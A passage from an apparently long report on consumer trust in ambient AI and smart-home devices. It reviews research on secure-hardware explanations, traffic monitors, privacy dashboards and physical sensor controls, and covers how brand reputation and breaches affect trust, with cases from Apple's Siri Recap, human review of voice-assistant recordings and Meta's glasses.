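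Apple also writes the software that carries out the checks. Chung and Badhe acknowledge that a dishonest operating system maker could ship a hostile update and forge the evidence that users see, but they exclude that case from their analysis because no privacy feature would survive it. Although the risk of discovery would discourage Apple from making such a change secretly, nothing technical prevents it from changing the system openly. It could announce next year that Siri Recap works better with full transcripts, as Amazon announced that Alexa needed its cloud, and owners would have to accept the change or stop using the feature.

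Very few people can check these limits themselves. Dittmar and colleagues needed a special iPhone, specialist tools and months of work to examine a system that Apple had documented unusually well. Ordinary owners rely on researchers like them to keep checking, and on journalists to report what they find. That is still better than relying on the vendor alone because, unlike the vendor, researchers benefit from exposing its lies.

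### Explaining secure hardware to buyers

Secure hardware can influence a purchase only if buyers know about it and trust that it works. In 2024, McCall and colleagues surveyed 966 American adults to learn which explanation of trusted execution environments would work best and whether a good one would make people more willing to use a product. Only about 7% had heard of the technology.

They gathered 36 existing explanations, many from technology companies and others from places such as Wikipedia and Reddit, and picked out common themes. From these they wrote 12 short explanations by combining three choices:

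- The opening sentence mentioned a protected area of the physical computer, or stated that the technique works even if the rest of the computer is not trustworthy, or gave no such detail.
- The next sentence described the protection in technical language ("confidentiality and integrity") or in plain language (only authorised people can view or change the program and data).
- Half the explanations ended by stating that the data stays protected even when other software on the computer behaves maliciously.

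In the first survey, 469 people each read one explanation and considered two imaginary offers, one of a place in a medical study and one of a smart home device (either a voice assistant or a light bulb). They rated how willing they would be to accept each offer and how safe their data would be, and answered ten true-or-false questions.

The sentence about malicious software helped most. In three of the four scenarios, it multiplied the odds of a correct answer about that threat by 2.7 to 3.7. Plain language helped people understand who could see the data, although the effect was statistically significant in only one scenario. People did well when the explanation contained the answer and worse when they had to work it out. They correctly answered 86.5% of questions about what the hardware can do, but only 71.5% of those about its limits. While 87% knew that the team running the project could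 access the data, only 57% concluded that the same team could steal it.

Understanding more did not make people more willing to accept the offer. In every scenario, 20% to 22% would definitely accept and slightly more than half might. No version of the explanation made a significant difference. Experience with smart home devices mattered far more, multiplying the odds of greater willingness to buy the device by 2.3 to 3.3.

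The second survey, of 497 other people, added a page of frequently asked questions and a group who got no explanation. Participants' willingness again hardly changed. Of the people who had some information about the hardware, 80% said its use made them feel their data was safe, compared with 52% of those who had none. But the information did not make people feel better about the company, its staff, the data it collected or its purpose. Many participants worried about past data breaches, future uses of their data, or a company collecting more than it needed. The word "trusted" put some people off, and one participant wrote the question that became the paper's title.

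People in these scenarios had good reason to hesitate, because the hardware kept intruders out but a small team at the company could still see the data, and the company might reuse it to develop other products. Siri Recap is supposed to keep out the vendor's staff as well, so the study may underestimate the effect of a stronger guarantee. The participants were also not spending money. Everyone, including the people who got no explanation, read that a trusted execution environment would protect the data, so the study measured the effect of explaining the hardware rather than the effect of having it.

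*Trust TEE?* (2023), a study of smart homes by Pratik Musale and Adam Lee, had a more encouraging result. According to McCall and colleagues, it found that knowing secure hardware protected data in the cloud could make people more comfortable with devices collecting it, especially if they understood the hardware. For example, people who understood it were significantly more comfortable with data collection when the device notified them.

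McCall and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to method. Musale and Lee asked about particular conditions for sharing data, while McCall and colleagues asked about willingness and safety overall. Someone can be more comfortable with a speaker that sends data under one condition and still not want the speaker. McCall and colleagues suggest repeating the earlier study with their own best explanations, which would test this. People who like technology may also find secure hardware easier to understand and be more relaxed about sharing data, in which case understanding would not be what made them comfortable. That could explain part of Musale and Lee's result, but not that of McCall and colleagues, who assigned the explanations at random.

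McCall and colleagues conclude that experts should decide when to use such hardware based on the technology they are developing and the data it needs, not on whether it makes customers more willing. The vendor therefore has to be prepared to pay for a protection that may not increase sales.

### People near the watch

Much of the early reaction to Siri Recap separated Apple's security from the feature's effect on other people. Fleishman, who has followed Apple's privacy record for nearly 30 years, felt reassured by Private Cloud Compute but objected to the features on behalf of everyone nearby. *Live Rewind Is a Creepy Part of Apple’s Audio Intelligence Suite*, by the blogger Nick Heer, accepts that Apple is doing all it can to make Live Rewind secure. In *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* (2026), a specialist in extracting evidence from Apple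 devices respected the engineering but was sceptical about "the part of the problem that no chip design can fix".

Tests of the beta version confirmed some of these worries. In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (Cox, 2026), the reporter Joseph Cox describes wearing the watch with Siri Recap set to listen all day. *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that while Cox typed in a café, the watch summarised the barista's conversations with other customers, including their holiday plans and the city where someone's girlfriend's family lives. At home, it summarised a therapy session Cox's partner was having and parts of a phone call the partner took in another room. The partner said the summary of the therapy session was inaccurate.

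Encryption does not help in that situation. It can keep Apple from reading about the therapy session, but the person wearing the watch still receives the summary and may be the person the patient was talking about. Apple designed the system to inform the wearer, and a bystander's privacy depends on what the wearer learns.

Apple does take measures for people nearby, and each has a gap.

| Apple's measure | What it can do for people nearby | Where it falls short |
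|---|---|---|
| Summaries do not attribute speech to speakers | Makes it harder to tell who said what | Names that people mention can still appear, and the wearer often knows who was there |
| Software favours the conversation most audible to the wearer | Leaves out passers-by | It summarised other customers in Cox's café |
| Summarising pauses when the wearer listens through paired headphones or uses noise cancelling | Leaves out talk the wearer is not part of | It does nothing when the wearer is simply not paying attention |
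| Live Rewind plays a chime and an animation | Tells people that the wearer has used it | Cox found the chime sometimes inaudible, and Siri Recap has no such signal |
| Filters remove financial details and identity numbers | Keeps some sensitive facts out of summaries | Apple warns that the filters may miss some |

The chime also comes too late to give anyone a choice, because the watch has already captured the 15 seconds of speech that the wearer is about to read. Heer doubted that an explanation of the safeguards would satisfy someone who had just heard their own words read back. TechRadar suggested that the feature might face a backlash like the one against Meta's glasses.

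Apple says that Siri Recap "doesn't produce a transcript", but the same document describes how the iPhone transcribes the audio and condenses the transcript. These statements are consistent only if a transcript that nobody can see and the phone soon deletes does not count as one. In *New Apple Watches have ears* (2026), a blogger who writes as Dr. Drang asked whether transcribing a conversation is not "a type of saving", and suggested that Apple should cover the legal costs of owners who get into trouble.

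Hardy (2026) reasonably argues in *Apple Watch Live Rewind and Siri Recap sound creepy* that the features are not the obvious privacy violations they seem. They are off until the owner turns them on, and they keep far less than a recorder does. Axios contrasts them with the many gadgets that record entire conversations. People who talk near a Siri Recap user are better protected than people who talk near one of those gadgets, since there is no audio to leak or replay. But this comparison assumes that the user would otherwise be wearing a recorder. Most people wear neither, so a watch that summarises conversations is a new exposure for those around them.

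Some of the protections for the wearer also work against bystanders. Siri Recap does not learn the wearer's voice, so the wearer does not have to give Apple's software a voice profile. *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Victoria Song, a reviewer at The Verge, who found that Siri therefore struggles to tell when the wearer is in a conversation. Song's watch summarised TikTok videos as if they were events in Song's life. A watch that recognised its owner's voice could more easily ignore conversations in which the owner said nothing, such as the ones in Cox's café, but it would have to hold more data about the owner.

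Apple's remaining measure is advice on its support page, which asks wearers to consider the people around them when conversations might be private or sensitive. In *Audio Intelligence*, Tsai (2026) quotes Fleishman, who took the need for such a warning as "the surest sign" that Apple should not release the features in this form. Bystanders' privacy therefore depends on the wearer's manners, and someone who sets the watch to listen all day, as Cox did, will not be thinking about the advice when a stranger starts to talk.

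## What happens when users see what their devices send

Ordinary owners can use a traffic monitor, a program that records where each device on a home network sends data, how often and how much. The monitor usually cannot read the data, because devices often encrypt it, and owners can't examine a vendor's servers. An owner might therefore learn that a speaker contacts an advertising company several times an hour, but not what the speaker sends or what the company does with it.

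### What people expected and what they find

Whether seeing what a device sends raises or lowers an owner's trust depends partly on what the owner believed beforehand. Prior beliefs are also the starting point of expectation-confirmation theory, which researchers use to explain why people keep using a product or give it up. In Anol Bhattacherjee's 2001 version for information systems, people form an expectation, use the system, and judge how far their experience confirms what they expected. Confirmation makes them more satisfied, which strengthens their intention to keep using the system. The theory covers people who already own a device, whereas privacy labels address people who have yet to buy one.

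Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to privacy in *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations*. They studied owners' expectation that smart home devices handle personal data in their owners' interests, which is close to what Mayer, Davis and Schoorman call benevolence.

The field study used IoT Inspector, a free program that lists the internet domains each device contacts, their locations, and how often the device contacts advertising and tracking companies. The researchers invited everyone on the program's waiting list. Participants answered a few questions, browsed the report about their own devices for at least five minutes, and then answered more questions. They could also tick the connections they would want to block in future. Of the 152 people who began, 35 finished.

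Because so few finished, Khatun and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 132 American adults who used a smart speaker, television or camera. After an animated progress bar, each person saw a simulated report that appeared to describe their own device. The researchers explained afterwards that it was simulated. Both versions of the report showed the device sending 842 kilobytes to its manufacturer. One also showed it sending 90 kilobytes to advertising companies, and the other showed 1.2 megabytes, about 13 times as much.

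The table gives the main results. Each figure is the change in the second quantity, in standard deviations, when the first rises by one standard deviation, holding the other factors in the model constant.

| Link | Field study (35 people) | Experiment (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust beforehand and confirmation | 0.885 | 0.469 |
| Confirmation and satisfaction | 0.409 | 0.443 |
| Satisfaction and intention to keep using the device | 0.395 | 0.546 |
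| Satisfaction and wish to block connections | −1.263 | 0.140 (not significant) |
| Concern about data collection and wish to block connections | Not in the model | 0.409 |

In both studies, confirmation affected the intention to keep using the device indirectly, through satisfaction, and had no significant direct link with that intention. In the experiment, people who felt more able to use their devices unaided were more inclined to keep them (0.312).

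In the field study, less satisfied people wanted to block more, while in the experiment the wish to block depended mainly on how worried people had been about data collection before they saw any report. To explain the difference, Khatun and colleagues suggest that people looking at their own traffic may have weighed what they would lose by blocking it, and that a one-off simulation made blocking feel less consequential, but they did not test this.

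The field study measured satisfaction narrowly, by asking whether the devices' benefits could offset the risks of disclosing information. This is the same trade-off that the privacy calculus describes, an overlap Khatun and colleagues acknowledge. The link between satisfaction and continued use therefore shows mainly that people who think a device is worth the risk intend to keep it.

The amount of advertising traffic made little difference in the experiment. After allowing for earlier answers, people whose report showed heavy advertising traffic were on average no less satisfied, no more worried about data collection and no less inclined to keep the device than people whose report showed light traffic. Participants in a separate check could tell the two reports apart. The heavy-traffic report weakened the link between people's inclination to keep the device before and after seeing it, but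 this result was marginal (p = 0.042) and one of a dozen tests, so it may be due to chance.

### What "confirmed" can mean

The field study measured confirmation with a single question, which asked whether most of a person's expectations about how the devices handled their data "were confirmed". People could agree with this whether they had expected the devices to respect their privacy or to violate it.

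Before seeing the report, 11 of the 35 people agreed that their devices kept their best interests in mind, 15 disagreed and nine were neutral. Afterwards, 28 people said their expectations were confirmed, so at least 17 of those 28 had not expected the devices to serve their interests.

The same answers cast doubt on the coefficient of 0.885. The ordinary correlation between the answers people gave before and after cannot exceed about 0.80, however the answers are paired. The higher figure may come from a method that treats the seven possible answers as steps on an underlying scale that isn't measured directly, but either way, 35 people are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

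In the experiment, Khatun and colleagues asked five questions about confirmation, including this one. They dropped it because its loading was 0.543, against 0.872 or more for each of the others. A loading measures how closely the answers to one question follow the quantity that all the questions are meant to capture. The other four were about whether the device had done better than expected or had put the owner's interests first. They are clearer, but they measure approval rather than a match with expectations. The experiment's first link therefore shows that people who trusted their devices beforehand tended to approve of them afterwards, even though the report was invented.

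The experiment also changed its measure of prior trust, using statements such as "I expect my smart home devices to put my interest first". A person can agree with that as a prediction or as a demand, so people who demand good treatment without predicting it would score as trusting.

Of the 130 participants who wrote an answer, 77 said the data practices in the report were consistent with their expectations, and the share was nearly the same for the heavy and light versions. These 77 reacted to the practices in different ways. Some had known what to expect. Fifteen accepted the practices as normal or unavoidable, and one of them wrote that "all smart devices are using and abusing our data". Twenty were relieved to see less advertising traffic than they had feared, and 16 of those had seen the light version.

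The field study has other weaknesses. Its participants had signed up for a program that monitors devices, so they were probably more curious about privacy than most owners. The researchers found no difference in earlier answers between those who finished and the 117 who did not, but people may have left for reasons those answers don't capture. The researchers conclude that satisfaction erodes when transparency tools reveal unexpected practices, but the field study measured satisfaction only once, after people had seen the report, so it cannot show a decline. The experiment measured satisfaction twice, but everyone saw a report, so there was no comparison group. Google partly funded the research and, according to Khatun and colleagues, had no influence on it.

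### Wrong in both directions

Khatun and colleagues did not record what each person's report showed, so they could not say whose expectations had been accurate. Other researchers have compared owners' beliefs with companies' practices, or at least their stated practices.

In February 2019, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google smart speakers for *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019). Both companies then kept recordings indefinitely unless the owner deleted them, and 48.3% of the owners knew this. Another 41.4% thought the companies kept recordings only temporarily, 4.3% thought they kept none, and the rest were unsure. More than half did not know about the web page where they could review their recordings. In an undated survey, YouGov found that 63% of speaker owners knew the manufacturer stored recordings in its cloud, but only about 41% knew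 they could access them.

When owners in Malkin and colleagues' study were wrong, they mostly thought companies kept less data than they did. Al-Ameen, Chauhan and colleagues (2021), in *A Look into User's Privacy Perceptions and Data Practices of IoT Devices*, found errors in both directions. They asked 42 people in Utah, most of them students, what connected devices did with data, and compared the answers with the devices' privacy policies. Each person judged four of the 28 devices.

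| Belief about the device | Type of device | Share of judgements that were wrong | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not keep data forever | Toys and games | 83.3% | Too favourable |
| It does not keep data forever | Health and exercise | 40.0% | Too favourable |
| It keeps data forever | Smart home | 58.3% | Too harsh |
| It encrypts stored data | Health and exercise | 56.7% | Too favourable |
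| It does not encrypt stored data | Smart home | 51.8% | Too harsh |
| It shares location with other companies | Health and exercise | 66.7% | Too harsh |

The health and exercise group, which included a Fitbit and a Samsung watch, comes closest to today's ambient AI devices. People overestimated those devices' encryption and underestimated how well they kept users' location private. Telling users to be more trusting or more suspicious would not fix both errors.

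These comparisons depend on the policies being accurate and clear, and Al-Ameen and colleagues did not test the devices themselves. The smart home group included Amazon's Echo Dot, and Malkin and colleagues report that Amazon kept its recordings until the owner deleted them. A policy that allows deletion may not count as keeping data "forever", although in practice owners don't delete most recordings. Some of the people who seemed too harsh may therefore have been right about what happens to the data.

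### Showing people their own data

Malkin and colleagues built a browser extension that played device owners up to five of their own recordings, chosen at random, without the researchers hearing them. Most owners found the recordings dull, and 55.2% would have deleted none of those they heard. Yet they said it would be unacceptable for the company to keep the recordings forever in 47.4% of cases. Hearing children's voices changed some people's minds, and one owner wrote, "I was kind of shocked to hear my son's voice in the recording". Almost a quarter of owners said they intended to take steps to protect their privacy because of what they had learned.

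Google's own display of users' data was more reassuring. Its My Activity page, launched in 2016, lets people see and delete their searches, the videos they watched and the places they went. For *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* (2021), Farke, Balash and colleagues asked 153 people how worried they were about Google's data collection and how much they benefited from it. The participants then spent two minutes exploring their own page and looked at nine of their past activities, some of them 18 months old. Many were surprised by the volume and detail of the data, but on average they became less concerned and saw more benefit. Only 25% said they would use Google's products differently, and those whose concern had risen were far more likely to say so.

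Farke and colleagues conclude that pages showing users their collected data are good for companies but may not improve users' privacy. *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2024) suggests this may be because the pages show what a company has collected without connecting it to how the company uses it. A list of old searches looks harmless, even boring. An ambient device's app has the same problem. Bee's transcripts, for example, show wearers what the microphone caught but not what happens to it afterwards.

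Seymour, Kraemer and colleagues (2020), in *Informing the Design of Privacy-Empowering Tools for the Connected Home*, let three British households watch their own traffic for much longer. Their system, Aretha, was a small computer and a screen that stayed on in each home for six weeks. For the first two weeks it only showed which companies the household's devices contacted. It then added short lessons on privacy, and in the last two weeks a tool for blocking any company the household chose. Aretha recorded traffic from 19 devices to 428 destinations.

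All three households became more aware of where their data went, which led to conversations. In one home, a son asked why the family was sending so much data to a weather service. Another family stopped their daughter from sharing accounts and planned to set up a spare email address for signing up to apps. The mother said she felt more in control.

Hardly anyone used the blocking tool. One participant's devices had contacted 218 companies, and people couldn't tell which companies their devices needed. After a father of five blocked one company, the comments on YouTube videos disappeared, and he was reluctant to block others because he might not have time to fix whatever broke. A list of names can also lead people to suspect the wrong companies. Participants worried more about unfamiliar names than about large companies they knew, although the three biggest destinations received an average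 of 74% of a household's traffic.

Three households are too few to show how common these reactions are, and these volunteers were interested enough to keep an extra computer at home. But they acted on real traffic for weeks, while Khatun and colleagues' participants only answered a survey. This difference matters because blocking has drawbacks that people don't experience when answering a survey.

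Traffic monitors would also miss much of what ambient AI devices do. Siri Recap sends its condensed text to Apple's servers through the wearer's iPhone, and IoT Inspector covers only equipment that looks like a smart home device, so it would probably miss the phone. A monitor that covered phones would show that data had gone to Apple, but users could only guess from its size whether it was a summary or a full transcript.

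### Controls that people can check by eye

People understand that a laptop camera cannot see through a piece of tape. They can check that the tape is still there without a monitoring tool, and a remote attacker cannot remove it. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (Do, Wu et al., 2026) argues that vendors should build controls with the same qualities. Users should be able to change a sensor's state with a physical action they understand, and to see which state it is in. The sensor should also switch off when they stop using it.

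Most existing controls fall short of this. Attackers have found ways to keep the indicator light off on some laptops while the camera is on. A smart speaker's mute button may cut off the microphone, but the user sees only a light change colour and has to trust that the microphone is off. Some of Lau and colleagues' interviewees preferred to unplug the speaker, but then they have to wait for it to restart before using it again. Only about 5% of the smart speaker owners Malkin and colleagues studied mentioned using the mute button to protect their privacy, and another 4% said they unplugged the device.

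Do and colleagues describe three prototypes, each of which increased trust in a small experiment.

- **A webcam cover** made of film that turns clear when the user presses a button and goes opaque again when the camera's light switches off. Twenty people who already used webcam covers had more confidence in it than in a cover they had to replace by hand, partly because they often forgot to do so.
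- **A microphone** in a hinged case, powered by light. Closing the case visibly breaks the wire that supplies the power. Sixteen people who worried about secret recording trusted it more than an ordinary smart speaker.
- **A contactless tag**, like those in door passes, that works only while its owner presses a reservoir of coloured liquid to complete the antenna. Seventeen people trusted it more than ordinary tags, even ones in a protective wallet.

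The researchers tested their own inventions, and at least two of the groups consisted of people who were already cautious. They also defined trust as confidence that a privacy control works as expected, which is closer to what this report calls reliance on the control than to trust in the vendor. Someone can be confident that a lens cover works without trusting the company that made the camera. That may be the main advantage of such controls, since O'Neill argued that people don't need to trust where they have proof.

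A closed case proves only that the sensor cannot collect anything. Once the case is open, the user knows no more than before about storage, human review or model training, stages that Do and colleagues exclude because users cannot reach them. This is a serious limit for ambient devices, which are useful because they stay on. A wearer could close a microphone's case before seeing a doctor, but a pendant that its owner had to open for each conversation would lose much of its usefulness. These controls suit glasses better, because a wearer needs the camera only occasionally and a closed cover would reassure people nearby who cannot see the wearer's settings and may not trust a small light.

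Visible signs can also create unjustified confidence. For *Wearing Trust*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people in China, aged 61 to 76, who had used health wearables for at least four months. The participants could not see how accurate the sensors were, so they judged them by price, brand, the number of charts and how often the figures changed. One had suspected that the data from a device showing only a heart rate was made up, but believed another device because it showed curves, even though the participant could not explain them. With experience, people compared the readings with how their bodies felt, which was a better but still unreliable test.

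These interviews were about accuracy, and privacy rarely came up. Privacy is probably harder to judge from bodily sensations, because a wearer can feel a racing heart but can't feel whether a vendor has kept a recording. A privacy display with moving charts could win users' confidence just as a busy health app does. With a lens cover, however, users see the protection itself.

### When lower trust is the right result

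Transparency tends to raise trust when people discover that a device does less than they feared. The light advertising report relieved people in this way, and their extra trust would have been justified if the report had been real. Trust can also rise for weaker reasons. After viewing My Activity, people worried less about Google's data collection, although they had learned nothing about how Google used the data. They may reasonably have concluded that their records were mundane, but that is little evidence of what a company can infer from thousands of them.

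People trust a company less when they discover something worse than they had assumed, but their trust may hardly change if they already assumed the worst. The owners in Malkin and colleagues' survey who thought recordings were temporary had trusted Amazon or Google based on a false belief. If learning the truth made them trust the company less, that was a correction, unless they also came to believe something else that was false, such as that the speaker recorded every conversation in the house.

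Khatun and colleagues recommend that vendors report their devices' data flows to users, and suggest that this need not reduce users' trust. They cite research in which a provider gained trust by pointing out its own system's flaws. This may be good advice for a vendor with decent practices, but a vendor that judges its privacy page by how satisfied people feel afterwards has a reason to show them dull records and leave out the uses they would object to. A better test is whether people's beliefs about collection, storage and sharing become more accurate. To apply it, researchers would have to record what people expect, what their devices do, and what people believe and do later. Khatun and colleagues call for a study over time that links these.

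Well-founded distrust is of little use to people who have no practical way to act on it. The father who lost his YouTube comments had learned where his data went but not which connections he could safely block. Khatun and colleagues propose that a device let its owner refuse a particular flow of data, such as advertising traffic, and explain in plain words what will stop working. The owner could then trust the vendor to answer spoken requests without letting it pass anything to advertisers.

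## How a company's record builds or destroys trust

Few owners monitor their devices' traffic, and those who do cannot see what happens on a vendor's servers. Most people judge a vendor by its name, which they often know from a different kind of product.

### Trusting a familiar name

Zheng, Apthorpe and colleagues (2018), in *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy*, interviewed 11 people from eight American households that each had several connected devices. All said they had done a lot of research before buying, and they chose based on online reviews and brand reputation. They thought big technology companies had the skill to protect their data, and many had the same confidence in makers of lamps and home appliances, which had little experience with connected products. One said that Philips and Belkin were "a little more household names so a little easier to trust". None of them checked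 what the companies did with data. Another participant assumed that the hubs controlling the devices were "doing some magic".

The 11 people interviewed were well placed to check, since seven of their eight households included someone with a background in computer science or the technology industry. All of them already owned devices, so the interviews could not show how many people a company's bad reputation had kept from buying. They did not trust every kind of company equally. All 11 objected to their internet provider seeing data from their devices, mainly because they saw no benefit to themselves. Yet Comcast, an internet provider, also sells smart home equipment, so people may trust or distrust the same company depending on what kind of business they think it is.

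A good name for lamps is evidence of ability in making lamps. It is weak evidence about encryption, for the same reason that a Bee's good summaries are weak evidence about Amazon's security. But one of the interviewees had a better argument. Companies have "a big incentive" to protect privacy, this person said, because otherwise people won't use the product. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler set out the general form of this argument in 1981. A seller keeps a promise that customers cannot check if cheating would cost it more in future business than it gains now. For a vendor's privacy promise, the condition is roughly

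S < d × R

where S is what the vendor saves by breaking the promise, d is the chance that someone finds out, and R is the profit it would then lose.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a vendor could save $10 million by sending unfiltered recordings to a cheap contractor, and that the chance of a scandal, d, is 5%. If a scandal would cost a famous company $500 million, its expected loss is $25 million, so it has a financial reason to keep its promise. A start-up with only $50 million to lose has an expected loss of $2.5 million, so it does not. A buyer who knows nothing about a big brand's servers can therefore still have good reason to prefer it.

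The argument depends on d, the chance that cheating is detected, and R, the loss if it is, and both are hard to know. Philips built its reputation on products whose failures buyers notice, so d was close to 1. For data handling, d is much lower. R could also be low if customers keep buying after a scandal. If R in the example were $100 million instead of $500 million, the expected loss would be $5 million and the famous company would gain by cheating.

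### Borrowing a name

A company without a good reputation can rely on another company's. Meta's first successful glasses carried the Ray-Ban brand, which belongs to the eyewear maker EssilorLuxottica. Pero (2026), in *Meta Thinks 'Social Learning' Can Fix Smart Glasses' Privacy Problems*, argued that the partnership had been crucial partly because nearly everyone is comfortable with Ray-Ban, which is not true of Meta. Meta released several pairs without the Ray-Ban name in June 2026, but returned to the brand in September for Ray-Ban Audio, its first glasses without a camera. It also presented the singer Lisa as an ambassador for its glasses (Pero, 2026, *Meta’s Smart Glasses PR Cleanup Campaign Is in Full Swing*).

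Ray-Ban is known for frames and lenses, while Meta runs the servers, so the Ray-Ban name is no evidence of how the glasses' data is handled. The partnership does give Ray-Ban's maker, EssilorLuxottica, something to lose. The customers who sued Meta in March 2026 also sued EssilorLuxottica's American subsidiary. *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that EssilorLuxottica's share price nearly halved over the year to October while investors worried about privacy, among other things. EssilorLuxottica therefore has a motive to press Meta for better practices, though outsiders can't easily know whether it does.

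### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He gave 103 students 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant near their community and asked how strongly each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news had far more effect than good news. For instance, a cover-up of a safety problem lowered trust much more than a year without any reported problem raised it. One of the few pieces of good news with a strong effect was that a board of local people had the legal power to close the plant.

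Slovic gave four reasons why trust is easier to destroy than to build. Bad news usually comes as a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, whereas good management mostly means that nothing happens. People give bad events more weight than good ones, and they find sources of bad news more believable. Distrust also reinforces itself, because people who distrust an organisation avoid the contact that might change their minds and interpret its later actions in the worst light.

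It is partly reasonable for customers to lose trust faster than they regain it, at least when misconduct is hard to see. In an invented example, a careful vendor has a 1% chance of a privacy scandal in any year and a careless one has a 10% chance. A customer who starts out 80% confident that a vendor is careful should be 81.5% confident after a year without a scandal and 28.6% confident after a year with one. Getting back to 80% would then take about 24 years without a scandal. Recovery is slow because either kind of vendor will probably avoid a scandal in a given year, so a quiet year is weak evidence that a vendor is careful.

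The asymmetry between building and losing trust should be smaller for things users can see. An app that gets summaries right day after day gives users plenty of good evidence of the vendor's ability, and one bad summary doesn't cancel it.

Slovic asked students to rate invented events on a questionnaire and did not measure their trust before and after real ones. His result could also arise because people who already dislike nuclear power discount good news about it. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tested this explanation in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect on average, but people with clear views for or against the food mostly interpreted events to fit those views. Slovic's claim that bad news counts for more held only among people in the middle.

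If that carries over to technology companies, a scandal damages a company's standing most among people who have no firm opinion of it. People who already dislike Meta would take the news as confirmation, and people devoted to Apple would excuse the company. Meta may also have had less trust to lose than most, since the Americans in Cvetkovic and colleagues' survey trusted social media companies even less than AI companies.

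### What data breaches cost companies

Kelly Martin, Abhishek Borah and Robert Palmatier measured the commercial damage caused by customers' data vulnerability in *Data Privacy: Effects on Customer and Firm Performance* (2017). They distinguished four kinds of vulnerability: a company holds customers' data, a close rival suffers a breach, the company itself suffers one, or someone misuses the data. In their experiments, merely learning that a company had access to personal data made people feel more violated and trust it less. In a field study of customers of 15 companies, these feelings helped explain why more vulnerable customers gave false information, complained to others and switched to competitors.

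An event study of 414 public companies that suffered data breaches compared each company's share return around the day of the news with the return expected from the movement of the whole market. The breached companies lost value on average, and so did their close rivals, presumably because investors thought the same thing could happen to them. A more severe breach hurt the breached company more but helped its rival, probably because more customers were looking for somewhere else to go. Companies that told customers how they used data and gave them some control over it lost less value.

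Earlier evidence suggests that investors react only briefly to privacy breaches. In *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, Alessandro Acquisti, Allan Friedman and Rahul Telang (2006) found that share prices fell by about 0.6% on the day a breach was announced, but the effect stopped being statistically significant within days. Share prices are also an indirect measure of trust, because investors care about fines and legal fees as well as lost customers.

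Customer records are more direct evidence. Ramkumar Janakiraman, Joon Ho Lim and Rishika Rishika (2018) followed the purchases of a retailer's customers before and after it announced a breach. The customers spent less, and some moved from the sales channel where the breach had happened to the retailer's other channels. Those who had bought the most were more forgiving. Many customers seem to have stayed with the company but avoided the part of the business that had failed. An owner of camera glasses who loses confidence could similarly buy a pair without a camera from the same vendor.

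All three studies concern breaches, which are mainly failures of ability because an outsider usually gets hold of data the company meant to protect. A vendor that has its own contractors watch recordings does so deliberately, which gives customers reason to doubt its integrity or benevolence instead. The studies are therefore only a rough guide to what happens when customers learn about human review.

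### The people who listened to voice assistants

Amazon, Google and Apple all made reassuring statements about privacy before 2019. Apple's were the boldest. In January 2019 it put up a billboard in Las Vegas that read "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone". Amazon told Alexa users that it used their requests to train its speech recognition systems, but did not explicitly say that people listened to some of them.

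All three companies used human reviewers to find out where their software had misheard. Bloomberg reported in April 2019 that Amazon had thousands of people around the world doing this for Alexa, in places including Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania. Some reviewed as many as 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift. The clips came with the customer's first name, account number and device serial number, but not their full name and address. Two workers said they had heard what they believed was a sexual assault.

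In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor. By its count, 153 were conversations recorded even though nobody had clearly said the wake words. Later that month a contractor told *The Guardian* that people checking Siri's recordings regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex, and that the Apple Watch and the HomePod speaker made the most accidental recordings.

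The companies confirmed the practice and stressed how little of the audio it covered. Google put the share at about 0.2% of clips, and Apple at less than 1% of daily Siri activations. At 0.2%, a stranger would still listen to about seven requests a year from someone who makes ten a day. The workers' descriptions of particular recordings were harder to confirm, apart from those that VRT had heard for itself.

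Google and Apple suspended the reviews that summer. Apple apologised, and later resumed them using only its own employees and only recordings from people who had opted in. Google also made people choose again whether to take part. Amazon kept its reviews going but added a setting that let customers opt out.

People kept buying smart speakers after the VRT story. The research firm Canalys estimated that companies shipped 28.6 million worldwide between July and September 2019, 45% more than a year earlier. Amazon's shipments rose by 66%. Google's fell by 40%, but they had already fallen by 20% between April and June, before the story appeared, so it may not explain the drop. Much of the worldwide growth came from Chinese companies that had no part in the scandal, but ownership also grew in the United States. The trade site Voicebot estimated that the number of American adults with a smart speaker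 rose from about 66 million in January 2019 to about 88 million a year later.

These figures do not prove that the revelations had no effect, because nobody knows how many speakers the companies would have sold without them. Speakers were also cheap, and many people got them as gifts. Non-owners may have reacted more than owners, since privacy became a much more common reason for not having a speaker between 2018 and 2020. Still, any loss of sales was too small to stop rapid growth. In the inequality, R was small for Amazon, which changed its practice the least.

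### Meta's glasses, from promise to discovery

Seven years later, Meta was selling glasses with a similar hidden stage. When it opened orders for the Ray-Ban Meta glasses in September 2023, it described them as "built with privacy at their core" (Gioino, 2026, *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*). Its later marketing called them "designed for privacy, controlled by you".

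Meta stated in its terms for AI services that it would review people's interactions with its AI, and that the review could be "automated or manual". According to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*, the company kept voice recordings for product improvement only if the user agreed. But the assistant automatically processed speech, images and sometimes video to work, users could not turn this off, and Meta could share the data with third parties. Gioino, by contrast, describes the footage that people reviewed as coming from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. Either way, an owner who read only the slogan would not have expected people to watch the footage.

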